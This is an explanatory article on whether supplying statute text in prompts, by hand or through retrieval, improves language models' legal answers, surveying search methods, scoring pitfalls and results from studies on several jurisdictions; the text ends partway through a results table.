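# Does giving a language model the text of the law make its legal answers more accurate?

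## Statutes, language models and the law in the prompt

A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. People now ask many of their questions about statutes to large language models, programs that write text by predicting one small piece at a time. A model given only the question answers from what it learned in training, and models recall statutes poorly. The common remedy is to put the text of the law in the prompt, by hand or through a search system. This often helps, but its success depends on several conditions, many of which researchers have measured separately.

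### How a statute is built

The section is the basic unit of a statute. US federal drafters aim for one proposition per section and divide it into subsections (a), paragraphs (1), subparagraphs (A), clauses (i) and subclauses (I). The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) gives their usual starting order as the general rule, then exceptions and special rules, with definitions and the effective date towards the end. "Provision" is the general word for a numbered unit of any size.

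An invented act with a rule, a definition, an exception and a penalty shows the parts at work. Call it the Deposit Act.

> Section 1. A landlord shall return a tenant's security deposit within 21 days after the tenancy ends.
>
> Section 2. In this Act, "security deposit" means any money, other than rent, that a tenant pays the landlord before moving in.
>
> Section 3. Section 1 does not apply to a landlord who lives in the same building as the tenant.
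>
> Section 4. A landlord who violates section 1 shall pay the tenant twice the security deposit, in place of the deposit itself.

Suppose Ana paid a $300 pet fee before she moved in, and her landlord has kept the money since her tenancy ended 25 days ago. Section 2 counts the fee as a security deposit, although it wouldn't be one in everyday speech. Killion (2020) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation* that a statutory definition controls wherever it applies, even against the ordinary meaning of the word. The landlord is therefore four days late in returning the money. Section 3 would excuse him if he lived in Ana's building, but he lives across town, so he owes her $600 under section 4, which doubles the sum. A reader who relied on the everyday meaning of "deposit" would conclude that he owes nothing, and one who missed section 4 would conclude that he owes $300.

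The verb in section 2 also matters, because drafters conventionally use "means" for a complete list and "includes" for a list that can also cover things they did not name.

Sections 3 and 4 refer back to section 1 and make no sense without it. Real legal codes contain similar cross-references. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) pairs housing-law questions with the state statutes that answer them. One Alabama passage gives a tenant the remedies in "Section 35-9A-407" if the landlord violates "subsection (a)". Someone who reads only that passage can't tell what the landlord must not do or what the remedies are.

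Statutes also change. Say that section 1 of the Deposit Act gave landlords 30 days until 2025, when the legislature passed an act to strike "30" and insert "21". Ana's landlord still has five days under the old text, but he owes $600 under the new one. The original printed law keeps the old text because, as the House Office of the Legislative Counsel points out, nobody updates it after an amendment. The United States Code, which rearranges federal laws by subject, does include the change, but its editors often split up an act and renumber its sections.

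### What a model stores and what it reads

Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The model retains the Deposit Act as a tendency to produce certain words after others, not as a file that can be opened and checked. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the law, as Zheng and colleagues note, keeps changing. If the training text contained mostly the older version of section 1, the model will lean towards answering 30 days.

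The prompt is a separate way to give a model the law, since the model processes that text afresh with every question. Whole legal codes tend to exceed the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. Zheng and colleagues assembled 1.8 million passages of state statutes, with an average length of 349 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The largest jurisdiction in their collection has about 156,000 passages, or roughly 54 million tokens at that average length, which is more than any widely used model can take in.

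In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program chooses which statutory text to put in the prompt. The statutes are first divided into passages. The program scores each passage against the question, either by counting shared words or by converting both into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It then adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model's parameters don't change, so without the passages it would answer "30 days" again. Commercial legal research tools work the same way.

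### One question in four conditions

Experiments on this subject mostly compare a few standard set-ups. In a simpler case than Ana's, Ben's tenancy ended 25 days ago, and his landlord, who lives across town, has not returned his security deposit. The question is whether the landlord is late. The answer is yes, and section 1 is the governing provision, meaning the one that decides the question. Any other provision in the prompt is a distractor.

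| Condition | What the prompt holds besides Ben's question | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No legal text | The model's memory |
| Retrieved | Whatever the search returns: perhaps sections 1 and 4, perhaps section 4 and a rule on shop leases | Search and model together |
| Supplied-law | Section 1, which the experimenter puts there, often among distractors | The model's use of the right text |
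| Withheld | Sections 2, 3 and 4, without section 1 | Memory plus whatever help similar text gives |

Papers also call the supplied-law condition the "oracle" or "gold" condition.

Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, ran all four on Bangladeshi law. They began with 199 bar examination questions, but the answer key gave only the right option and not the section behind it, so they could not tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or the model. They therefore wrote 150 more multiple-choice questions, each with a known governing section. In the supplied-law condition, the model received that section and four others from the same act. In the withheld condition, another section of the act replaced the governing one, so the prompt still held five. Subtracting closed-book accuracy from supplied-law accuracy gives the effect of adding five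 sections of law, while subtracting withheld accuracy instead gives the effect of the governing section alone.

Comparisons of a model's answers with and without the text of the law rarely isolate the effect of that text completely. *GPBam* (2026), a set of 81 German public-law cases, has closed-book, retrieved and supplied-law conditions. A prompt that contains statutes also needs wording to introduce them, so some of the difference in scores may come from that wording.

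### Where an answer can fail

Between the code and a correct answer for Ana there are six places to go wrong.

1. The search does not find the provision. Section 1 never reaches the prompt, or only its 30-day version does. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the result of an outdated version: an answer perfectly faithful to the retrieved text and wrong about the law.
2. The provision arrives cut from its context. Section 1 comes without section 2, and nothing in the prompt connects a pet fee with a deposit.
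3. The model overlooks it. Section 1 sits in the prompt among dozens of other sections, and the answer rests on one of those.
4. The model misapplies it. All four sections are there, and the model still treats 25 days as within the limit.
5. Memory overrides it. The prompt contains "21 days" and the answer contains "30".
6. The provision does not settle the question. Ana handed back her keys on the 1st, but her lease ran to the 15th. When did the tenancy end? The Act has no answer, and court decisions may or may not supply one.

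Published studies usually sort errors into broader categories. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) covers 27 test questions on Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act. The most common error was a failed search. For three questions, the governing section was not among the first ten results. Less often, the model chose the wrong section from the results, or named the right section but omitted the subsection. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), models scored slightly lower with retrieved excerpts of credit-card agreements than with the full agreements, mainly because the excerpts left out conditions, exceptions or linked sections, which statutes also contain.

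*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) sorts failures on its 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, into three categories. An answer that goes beyond the retrieved passages counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. If an answer keeps to the passages but is wrong, the error is attributed to the search when the relevant passage was not retrieved, and to the model's reasoning when it was.

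Some answers are marked wrong because of how the experimenter scores them. Mahadi and colleagues scored one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, in three ways on the same bar exam questions. It got 4.0% when a program accepted only answer lines in one exact format, 33.2% when the program looked for an answer letter anywhere in the output, and 51.0% when the researchers took the letter the model gave the highest probability. A change that only improves how the answers are formatted can therefore look like a large gain in legal accuracy.

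### What better search can add

A line of arithmetic ties search and model together:

*A* = *r*·*a*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*a*₀

Here *A* is the accuracy of the whole system and *r* is the chance that the governing provision reaches the prompt. The model's accuracy is *a*₁ when the provision arrives and *a*₀ when other text arrives instead. The formula averages over these two groups of questions, so it holds for any system. Failed searches lower *r*, and *a*₁ falls when the model overlooks the provision, misapplies it or contradicts it from memory.

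Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search retrieves the provision for 70 questions in 100, and that the model answers 90% of those correctly and 50% of the others. Then *A* = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78. If a better search raises *r* by 10 points to 0.80, accuracy rises by only 4 points, to 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

In general, write Δ*r* for the improvement in search and subtract the old accuracy from the new:

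(*r* + Δ*r*)·*a*₁ + (1 − *r* − Δ*r*)·*a*₀ − *A* = Δ*r*·(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

If *a*₁ and *a*₀ stay fixed, better search adds only that much, and even a perfect search raises the system's accuracy only to *a*₁.

Zheng and colleagues make this argument about Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The right passage raised its accuracy on bar examination questions by about 20 points, so a 10-point gain in search could add only about 2 points. Their calculation uses closed-book accuracy in place of *a*₀, which assumes that the wrong text is no better or worse than no text. Experiments that measure *a*₀ directly find gaps that vary widely. In the Bangladeshi tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 94.0% with the governing section and 79.3% with it withheld, so a 10-point gain in search would add about 1.5 points. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with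 passages chosen partly for their power to mislead. The model scored 86.4% when a relevant passage was present and 39.8% when none was, so the same gain in search would add 4.7 points.

*a*₁ and *a*₀ probably change somewhat when the search changes. With their own company's search model, Butler and Butler found the labelled passage for 86% of questions and got 94.0% of answers right. With OpenAI's, the figures were 52% and 76.5%. If *a*₁ and *a*₀ were the same in both cases, the formula would put *a*₁ at 101%, which is impossible. Perhaps the better search more often returned another useful passage when it missed the labelled one. With only 14 misses in 100, the result could also be chance. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages returned by stronger search systems are more misleading than those from weaker ones, which would reduce the benefit of a better search. The benefit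 may also be smaller than the formula predicts because the extra questions for which a better search finds the passage were hard to search for, and may be hard to answer too.

### When the wrong text is worse than none

When the text in a model's prompt is useless, its accuracy, *a*₀, can fall well below its closed-book accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on 37 general-knowledge questions, asking each several times. Closed-book, the model got 83.7% right. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined to answer every time, so *a*₀ was zero. The builders of a legal tool may want that behaviour.

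Retrieved text can also lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. When the text did not contain the answer, the models tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Misleading text does more direct harm. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), a fact-checking test built around misleading documents, all eight models scored lower with retrieved text than with none. Newer models may still have this problem. In *LexPath* (2026), retrieval gave inconsistent results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 on one set of legal questions, possibly because the search returned noisy or incomplete evidence.

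In law, whether added text raises or lowers accuracy seems to depend on how closely it relates to the question. When Mahadi and colleagues withheld the governing section but left other sections of the same act, two of their six models scored lower than they did with no text provided, and four scored higher, one by more than ten points. Legal text with no bearing on the question lowered all six models' scores on the English bar examination questions, by one to five points, but lowered only one model's score on the Bangla versions.

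The formula also shows how often the search must find the governing provision for retrieval to be more accurate than answering from memory. If *c* is closed-book accuracy and *a*₀ is below *c*, retrieval is more accurate only if *r* exceeds (*c* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀). With the invented numbers above and a closed-book accuracy of 60%, that threshold is 0.10/0.40, so the search must find the provision for more than one question in four. If the model declines whenever the provision is missing, *a*₀ is zero and the threshold rises to two in three.

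## Accuracy when the governing section is in the prompt

Researchers can measure *a*₁, the limit on what better search can achieve, by supplying the governing provision themselves.

### Tax questions in 2023

*Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this on US tax law. Its multiple-choice questions, of seven types, were generated by a program with random names and amounts, so they could not have been in any model's training data. In one, Zahra owns property worth $41,000 with a basis (the figure from which tax law measures a gain or loss) of $33,000. She dies and leaves it to Dylan, who sells it for $37,000. The basis of inherited property resets to its value at the owner's death, here $41,000, so Dylan has a loss of $4,000. Under the old basis, he would have a gain of $4,000. GPT-4 answered correctly with legal text in its prompt.

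Researchers tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, without any legal text, with four passages from a search, and with the correct provision. They concluded that more relevant law "weakly" raised accuracy for most of the models. GPT-4 in particular did clearly better with the correct provision than with the search results, but moving to a newer model raised accuracy more consistently than adding text did. The older models had small context windows, the smallest 2,049 tokens, so the researchers sometimes had to cut the legal text to fit, which may explain part of the weak effect.

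### Six small models and Bangladeshi law

Mahadi and colleagues designed their 150 supplied-law questions to show which part of the added text helps. The questions cover six acts on the Bangladeshi bar syllabus, half in Bangla and half in English. GPT-5.6-Luna, a large model, drafted them. Two of the researchers checked each question against its section and threw out 20. Two legally trained reviewers later confirmed every remaining answer. The six models tested have about one to five billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

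In the scores below, a question counts as right only if the model picked the correct option four times, with the options in a different order each time.

| Model | No law | Governing section and four others | Governing section replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
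| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% |

Five of the six models gained between 14.7 and 19.3 points from the five sections. The gains were about the same size in Bangla and in English.

That comparison alone doesn't show that the models used the governing section, because the five sections in the prompt also contained the act's vocabulary, neighbouring rules and some 1,600 characters of legal text, any of which might have helped. The withheld condition removes only the governing section and keeps almost all of this other material. The same five models lost between 8.0 and 15.3 points in that condition, so a good part of the gain came from the governing section itself.

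Probably little of the loss came from the replacement section misleading the models, since only one of the five, Gemma-4-E2B, scored lower in the withheld condition than with no law at all, and the difference was just 0.7 points.

The share of the gain that comes from the governing section differs a lot between models. The governing section accounts for all of Gemma-4-E2B's gain. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, other sections of the act raised accuracy by 10.7 points, and the governing section added only 8.0 more. Perhaps the neighbouring sections let a weak model rule out some wrong options. Comparing only the closed-book and supplied-law conditions would have made the governing section's effect on Qwen3.5-0.8B look more than twice as large as it was.

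The researchers also checked whether the models were choosing the option that repeated the most words from the supplied law. Always choosing that option gets 37% of the questions right, against 25% for guessing. On the 92 questions where a wrong option overlapped with the law more than the right one did, the five models still gained 12.0 to 22.8 points when given the law.

These questions are easy in one respect, because each was written from a particular section that is sure to contain the answer. On the real bar examination questions in English, with five retrieved sections in the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B got only 50.8% right under the same strict scoring. Failed searches may explain some of the gap between that score and 94.0%.

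### How the scoring changes the result

Mahadi and colleagues rotated the options because a model may favour a position on the list regardless of the option's content. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25% on an ordinary four-option test. If a question counts as correct only when the model picks the right option in all four positions, that model scores zero and random guessing scores (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

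Supplying the law raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 56.7% to 63.3% when the answer options appeared in one fixed order, but the gain disappeared when the model had to answer correctly in all four orders. On the Bangla bar examination with retrieved sections, the same model's score fell from 34.7% in one order to 2.0% in all four, so most of its correct answers depended on the option's position.

For the other five models, supplying the law raised fixed-order accuracy by 11 to 17 points. It also made their answers less sensitive to position, which is why their gains are larger under strict scoring. Someone who asks a question once should expect a gain closer to the fixed-order one.

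The second control is to take the model's most probable answer letter. The prompt ends where the letter would come next, so the model writes nothing and can't lose marks for using the wrong format.

The scoring method matters most when researchers measure fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The training examples here included 541 multiple-choice questions with the answer in one exact format. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B followed that format in 5.8% of its answers. Afterwards it scored 54.0% on the bar examination questions under every scoring method. Its gain was therefore 50.0 points under the exact format, 20.9 when any answer letter counted, and 3.0 under option probabilities. Nearly all of the 50-point gain came from learning to write answers in the required format. For Gemma-4-E2B, fine-tuning appeared to raise the score by 10.1 points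 under the exact format and lower it by 2.5 under option probabilities.

The results of one Polish experiment are hard to interpret because it lacked such controls. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the knowledge test for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. No condition supplied the governing law directly. Instead, one search system added ten statutory provisions to the prompt, and a more elaborate one also drew on court decisions and commentary.

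With the ten provisions, GPT-4.1's score on 249 questions from past years rose only from 77.9% to 80.7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell slightly, from 69.5% to 68.7%. With the elaborate search, they scored 88.4% and 85.1%. Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, rose from 65.9% to 77.4%. The researchers therefore used the elaborate search for the real 2025 examination, where GPT-4.1 scored 74%, one question out of 50 more than its closed-book score. Because they had chosen the system for its results on the past papers, those results may overstate its accuracy.

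The simpler search was later run on the 2025 questions with the answer options included in the query. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 72% to 84%, but Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 64% to 54% with the same provisions in its prompt. The provisions may have made Claude less accurate, or the scoring program may have scored some of its answers incorrectly. The program took the first standalone "a", "b" or "c" in the output as the answer, and "a" is also a common Polish conjunction. In the closed-book runs, Karp and colleagues limited GPT-4.1 and Claude to ten tokens of output, while Bielik had 1,000. If the same limits applied with retrieval, Claude could have been marked wrong for opening with a few words of explanation, even if it would have reached the right answer.

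### Fine-tuning and reliance on the supplied text

A fine-tuned model may score higher because it has learned to use the law in its prompt, or because it now does better with or without that law. To separate the two, Mahadi and colleagues compared the benefit of the supplied sections before and after fine-tuning:

(fine-tuned with law − fine-tuned without law) − (original with law − original without law)

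For example, the original Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 57.3% when the prompt included the law, a gain of 18.7 points calculated from unrounded scores. The fine-tuned versions' average accuracy rose from 52.0% to 71.8%, a gain of 19.8 points. Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate, but it increased the gain from having the law in the prompt by only 1.1 points.

Across the six models this difference ran from −1.8 to +5.1 points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. With 150 questions the intervals are wide (−7.6 to +9.8 for Qwen3.5-0.8B), so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The training prompts also contained only the governing section, so the models had no practice picking it out of five sections. The two strongest models got worse. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.1% without the law in the prompt and from 94.0% to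 91.1% with it.

In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in how models quote. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions about Canadian federal statutes, always with the text of the act in the training prompt, and then checked the quotations in its answers to 195 new questions. With the act supplied, the fine-tuned model quoted about six times as often as the original, but hardly more reliably. The act did not support 19.5% of its quotations, compared with 21.1% of the original's. Without the act, the fine-tuned model quoted almost as often, but 83.2% of its quotations had no support in the text. Xu and colleagues measured only how closely the answers resembled those of a larger model, not whether they were legally correct.

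### Telling similar offences apart

Each of the Bangladeshi questions can be answered from one section, but a criminal charge often depends on a small difference between two similarly worded sections. Section 392 of the Indian Penal Code punishes robbery, section 394 covers robbery in which someone is hurt, and section 397 applies when the robber uses a deadly weapon. In *An Investigation into the Understanding and Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Paul, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts for 30 pairs of easily confused sections, involving 36 sections in all. They then gave two models the facts of 150 real cases, and the models had to name every section that applied.

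The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of the sections a model named that were correct with the share of the correct sections that it named. Scores were averaged so that rare offences counted as much as common ones. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 17.1 out of 100 to 26.5 when its prompt included the text of the easily confused sections. The score of a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 14.8 to 17.9.

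Both models could reproduce the sections word for word from memory, but they still answered more accurately when the prompt included the text. This suggests that a model that can reproduce a statute won't necessarily apply it to a set of facts.

The gain may not come entirely from the text of the law, because Paul and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which sections to supply. If section 392 applied, the prompt contained 392 and the sections that people confuse with it. The model therefore received both the law and a short list that was sure to include a right answer. When the list came from another program's predictions instead, GPT-4o-mini's score rose about half as much, to 21.7, though those predictions were also a source of help. The experiment did not test a prompt that named the same sections without their text, which would have shown how much the short list contributed.

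The experts also wrote a question for each pair, such as whether anyone used a deadly weapon. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 30.2, when given both the questions and the statutes. The other model did worse with the questions alone than with no help, and adding them to the statutes lowered its score from 17.9 to 15.1.

### Do stronger models gain less?

The text of the law can correct a wrong answer, and it can also spoil a right one. If *c* is closed-book accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the text corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

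*a*₁ − *c* = (1 − *c*)·*f* − *c*·*s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that providing the text corrects half of a model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 60% gains about 18 points. A model that starts at 95% loses about a third of a point, because it has few wrong answers to correct. If these two rates stay fixed, the gain shrinks as closed-book accuracy rises.

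Among the small models in the Bangladesh results, the gain didn't shrink much as starting accuracy rose, because *f*, the net share of errors removed by the supplied text, seems to have risen too. Qwen3.5-0.8B gained 18.7 points and Qwen3.5-4B gained 17.3, although the 4B model started with almost twice the accuracy. The 4B model had fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it made better use of the supplied sections, which removed a net 74% of its errors, compared with 30% for the 0.8B model.

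The gain is small when a model already answers most questions correctly from memory. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model that got 92.7% of three-option examination questions right from memory got 94.3% right when given the governing article, a difference of five questions out of 300.

Strong models can score near the maximum on multiple-choice tests, so written answers are a better test of them. Written tests are also expensive to run in several conditions, so *GPBam* tested only seven of its 32 models with retrieved statutes. The widest comparison that includes current frontier models is *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on 500 cases from three Thai courts. Each model had to give a verdict, its reasoning and the sections it applied. A panel of three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10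 on the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which gives at most 4 for a wrong verdict. In the supplied-law condition, the prompt contained the sections the court had relied on, as they stood on the day of the decision.

| Model | Closed-book | Court's sections supplied | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.05 | 4.29 | 2.24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 5.83 | 2.48 |
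| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.38 | 2.59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | at most 8.04 | at most 0.64 |

In this selection, the gain rises and then falls as models get stronger. The weakest model has learned almost no Thai law and can do little with a section when given one. The models in the middle have also learned little, but they can apply a section to a case, so they gain most. Claude Fable 5.1 gains less because it has already learned the law. In the closed-book test, it cited 6,157 sections and invented none. It may also have memorized some of the cases, since they come from published decisions, and that would reduce its gain further.

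The prompt in this test contained only the sections the court had thought important, which helped the models more than the text alone would. It showed them which sections mattered, and the marking scheme rewards naming those sections. Commercial models available only through their developers matched the court's citations with an F1 of 0.86 to 0.92 when given the sections, against 0.46 to 0.66 when they had to search for the law. Even so, the best of them gained well under a point, and most of their remaining errors were not caused by missing text. These models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers when the right sections were in the prompt.

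## Finding the governing section in a code

Outside experiments that supply the right section, a search program has to find it in a code with tens of thousands of sections. How often it succeeds is the *r* in the formula for a whole system's accuracy. Most programs first score every passage with a fast method, then reorder the best candidates with slower ones.

### Matching words

BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question:

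score(*q*, *x*) = Σ idf(*t*) · *f*·(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁·(1 − *b* + *b*·|*x*|/*L*))

The sum runs over the words *t* of the question *q*. Here *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the passage *x*, |*x*| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length. The weight idf(*t*), short for inverse document frequency, is larger for words that occur in fewer passages. The constants *k*₁ and *b* are usually 1.2 and 0.75.

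In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight. A word that occurs twice adds 1.375 times its weight, and more repetition can't raise this above 2.2 times, so a passage can't rank first just by repeating "landlord". In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence adds only 0.71 times the weight, because long passages contain more words of every kind.

Suppose Ana types "Can my landlord keep my pet fee?" The Deposit Act contains only one of her words, "landlord". Nearly every section of a housing code contains that word, so it gets almost no weight in the search. The top result will probably be a section about animals or application fees.

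### Why questions and statutes share few words

People describe what happened to them, but statutes cover whole classes of events and use defined terms. *STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Chinese legal questions from the public, gives the example of someone who asks what to do after being bitten by a pet. The relevant part of the Civil Code refers to "domestic animals" causing damage to others.

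*The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) measured the mismatch in wording between questions and US public-benefits documents, which are agency texts, not statutes. Formally worded questions shared 63% of their content words with the right passage, and plainly worded ones shared 11%. People type "food stamps" where the agency writes "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program". Adding a handwritten list of such equivalents to the plain questions raised recall@5, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first five results, from 44% to 80%. Some studies calculate recall@5 differently, counting a question as a success if any of its relevant passages appears in those results.

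The same gap appears in statutes. *LexPath* ran BM25 on several sets of Chinese questions. Recall@5 was 72.3% for questions from professional training materials and 37.5% for STARD's questions from the public. The wording of the questions probably explains most of the difference, because the two collections are almost the same size (about 57,000 and 55,000 articles). Recall@5 was 13.7% on a third set, consultation dialogues with members of the public, although that collection has only 17,228 articles.

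### Matching meanings

Vector search tries to match questions to passages without relying on shared words. A neural network turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings, and the program ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. Developers train the network on pairs of questions and passages, adjusting it until the vectors of matching pairs are close together and those of mismatched pairs are far apart. The vector for "pet fee" can then be close to the vector for "money that a tenant pays the landlord", even though the two phrases have no words in common.

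Vector search can return the wrong articles because similar texts get similar vectors, and a code contains many similar texts with different legal effects. In one *LexPath* example, the governing article is in a primary statute and defines an administrative penalty. The top results all mention administrative penalties, but they cover procedure or special cases and come from lower-ranking regulations. The researchers therefore trained their network on near misses like these, using articles of similar legal rank and articles linked by citation as examples of wrong answers.

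Vector search finds the right section more often than BM25 on some sets of legal questions and less often on others. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), vector search consistently beat BM25 on Korean statute questions. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* used Polish examination questions, which quote statutes closely, and found that BM25 ranked the right article first for 61.7% of questions, compared with 52.3% for vector search.

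### Merging two ranked lists

A program can run both searches and merge the results. BM25 scores and vector similarities are on different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

score(*a*) = Σ 1/(*k* + rank of *a* in each list)

The constant *k* is usually 60. Suppose the two searches rank three provisions for Ben's question about his late deposit like this:

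| Provision | Rank by words | Rank by vectors | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| A rule on shop leases | 5 | 1 | 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318 |
| Section 4 | 1 | 9 | 1/61 + 1/69 = 0.0309 |

Section 1 wins without coming first in either list because the constant *k* shrinks the advantage of first place over second. If *k* were zero, the rule on shop leases would win with 1.2 points to section 1's 1.0.

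Merging the results of two search methods seems to help when the methods are about equally good. *LexPath* put the scores of BM25 and a vector model, bge-m3, on a common scale and combined them. On Japanese bar examination questions, each method alone had a recall@5 of 73% to 74%, and the combination reached 79.8%. On STARD, the combination scored 45.7%, which was better than BM25 alone (37.5%) but worse than the vector model alone (47.5%). Rank fusion also slightly lowered recall in *Beyond Case Law*, where BM25 was the weaker method.

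### Expanding the question and reordering the results

Query expansion adds words, usually written by a language model, to the question before the search. Asked for the rule behind Ana's question, the model might write that a landlord must return a security deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends. That sentence supplies "return", "security deposit" and "tenancy", which all appear in section 1. The 30-day limit is out of date, but that does little harm as long as the program uses the sentence only to search and takes the answer from the text it finds.

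A model can also write questions in advance that each article would answer, and the program can match Ana's question against those.

Reranking comes last. Vector search processes the question and the passage separately, which makes it fast. A reranker processes them together, so it can detect that a section covers shop leases and not homes, but it is too slow to run on a whole code. It only reorders what the earlier stages found, so it cannot recover an article they missed. In the Polish study's best system, a small language model reordered 40 candidates. Without that step, the share of questions with the right article in first place fell from 72.3% to 44.7%, while the share with it in the first 20 fell much less, from 84.5% to 75.0%. The full system took a median of 7.8 seconds per question, answer included, compared with 0.7 seconds for BM25.

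### Housing statutes and bar examination questions

Zheng and colleagues built two test sets that measure both search and answer accuracy. Housing Statute QA comes from a database of eviction law, in which legally trained researchers had looked up the answers state by state. One question asks whether court records of eviction cases are public by default. Zheng and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no ones and kept 6,853 whose supporting statutes they could find in their collection of 1.8 million passages. Each search covers only the state in question, so the program searches 10,676 to 155,974 passages, which exclude other states' versions of the rule.

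Bar Exam QA has 1,195 questions from past US bar exams and 1,815 from a commercial practice book. Its roughly 857,000 passages are mostly paragraphs from court decisions, so it tests legal search in general more than statute search. A law student researched each past exam question and labelled a passage that supports the answer.

In both sets, the questions share few words with their labelled passages. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare words more weight, is 0.09 for housing and 0.07 for the bar examination, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 for two widely used sets of general-knowledge questions.

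The researchers tested BM25 and four vector models from the E5 family, with and without query expansion. To expand a query, they asked GPT-3.5 for the applicable legal rule or, if it did not know the state's law, the rule that typically applies to evictions. The figures below are recall@10. A housing question counts as a success if any of its labelled statutes is among the ten results.

| Search method | Housing, question alone | Housing, expanded | Bar exam, question alone | Bar exam, expanded |
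|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.8% | 51.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| E5-small | 34.4% | 42.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| E5-base | 45.8% | 51.4% | 8.4% | 17.6% |
| E5-large | 50.6% | 52.7% | 7.0% | 15.9% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 68.8% | – | – |

The last two cells are empty because the paper's figures for them conflict. It reports a recall of 15.3% for E5-Mistral-7B on the bar examination questions as a whole, but 3.3% and 11.9% on the two parts, and an average of those two figures can't exceed 11.9%.

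On housing questions, expansion helped BM25 most and the two largest vector models least, perhaps because those models can already match some questions to statutes that use different words. E5-large's recall on these questions was 50.6% when GPT-3.5 was asked to state a rule, but 43.8% when GPT-3.5 was asked to reason step by step to an answer. Paraphrasing the bar examination questions didn't help either.

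One bar examination question shows how a doubtful rule can still be useful for retrieval. A newspaper prints true rumours about a woman's parentage, and she sues for invasion of privacy. GPT-3.5 suggested that truth could be a defence, but the labelled passage says it is not. However, its expansion of the question also named the relevant kind of claim, "public disclosure of private facts", which the passage discusses but the question doesn't mention.

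On the housing questions, E5-Mistral-7B's recall@10 falls from 65.3% to 35.8% if every labelled statute has to be found. Some of those misses may be harmless, because a statute that supported the original multiple-choice question may be irrelevant to the yes-or-no version. The very low bar examination figures probably also overstate the problem, since courts restate the same rule in many decisions and only one passage per question is labelled.

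### From better search to better answers

Zheng and colleagues then gave the passages to two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. They also tried treating GPT-3.5's statement of the rule as a retrieved passage.

| Text in the prompt | Housing, GPT-4o-mini | Housing, Llama 3 8B | Bar exam, GPT-4o-mini | Bar exam, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5's statement of the rule | 68.5% | 70.2% | 47.9% | 42.7% |
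| Retrieved passage | 71.7% | 69.0% | 50.2% | 42.5% |
| Labelled passage | 78.0% | 75.3% | 62.8% | 57.4% |

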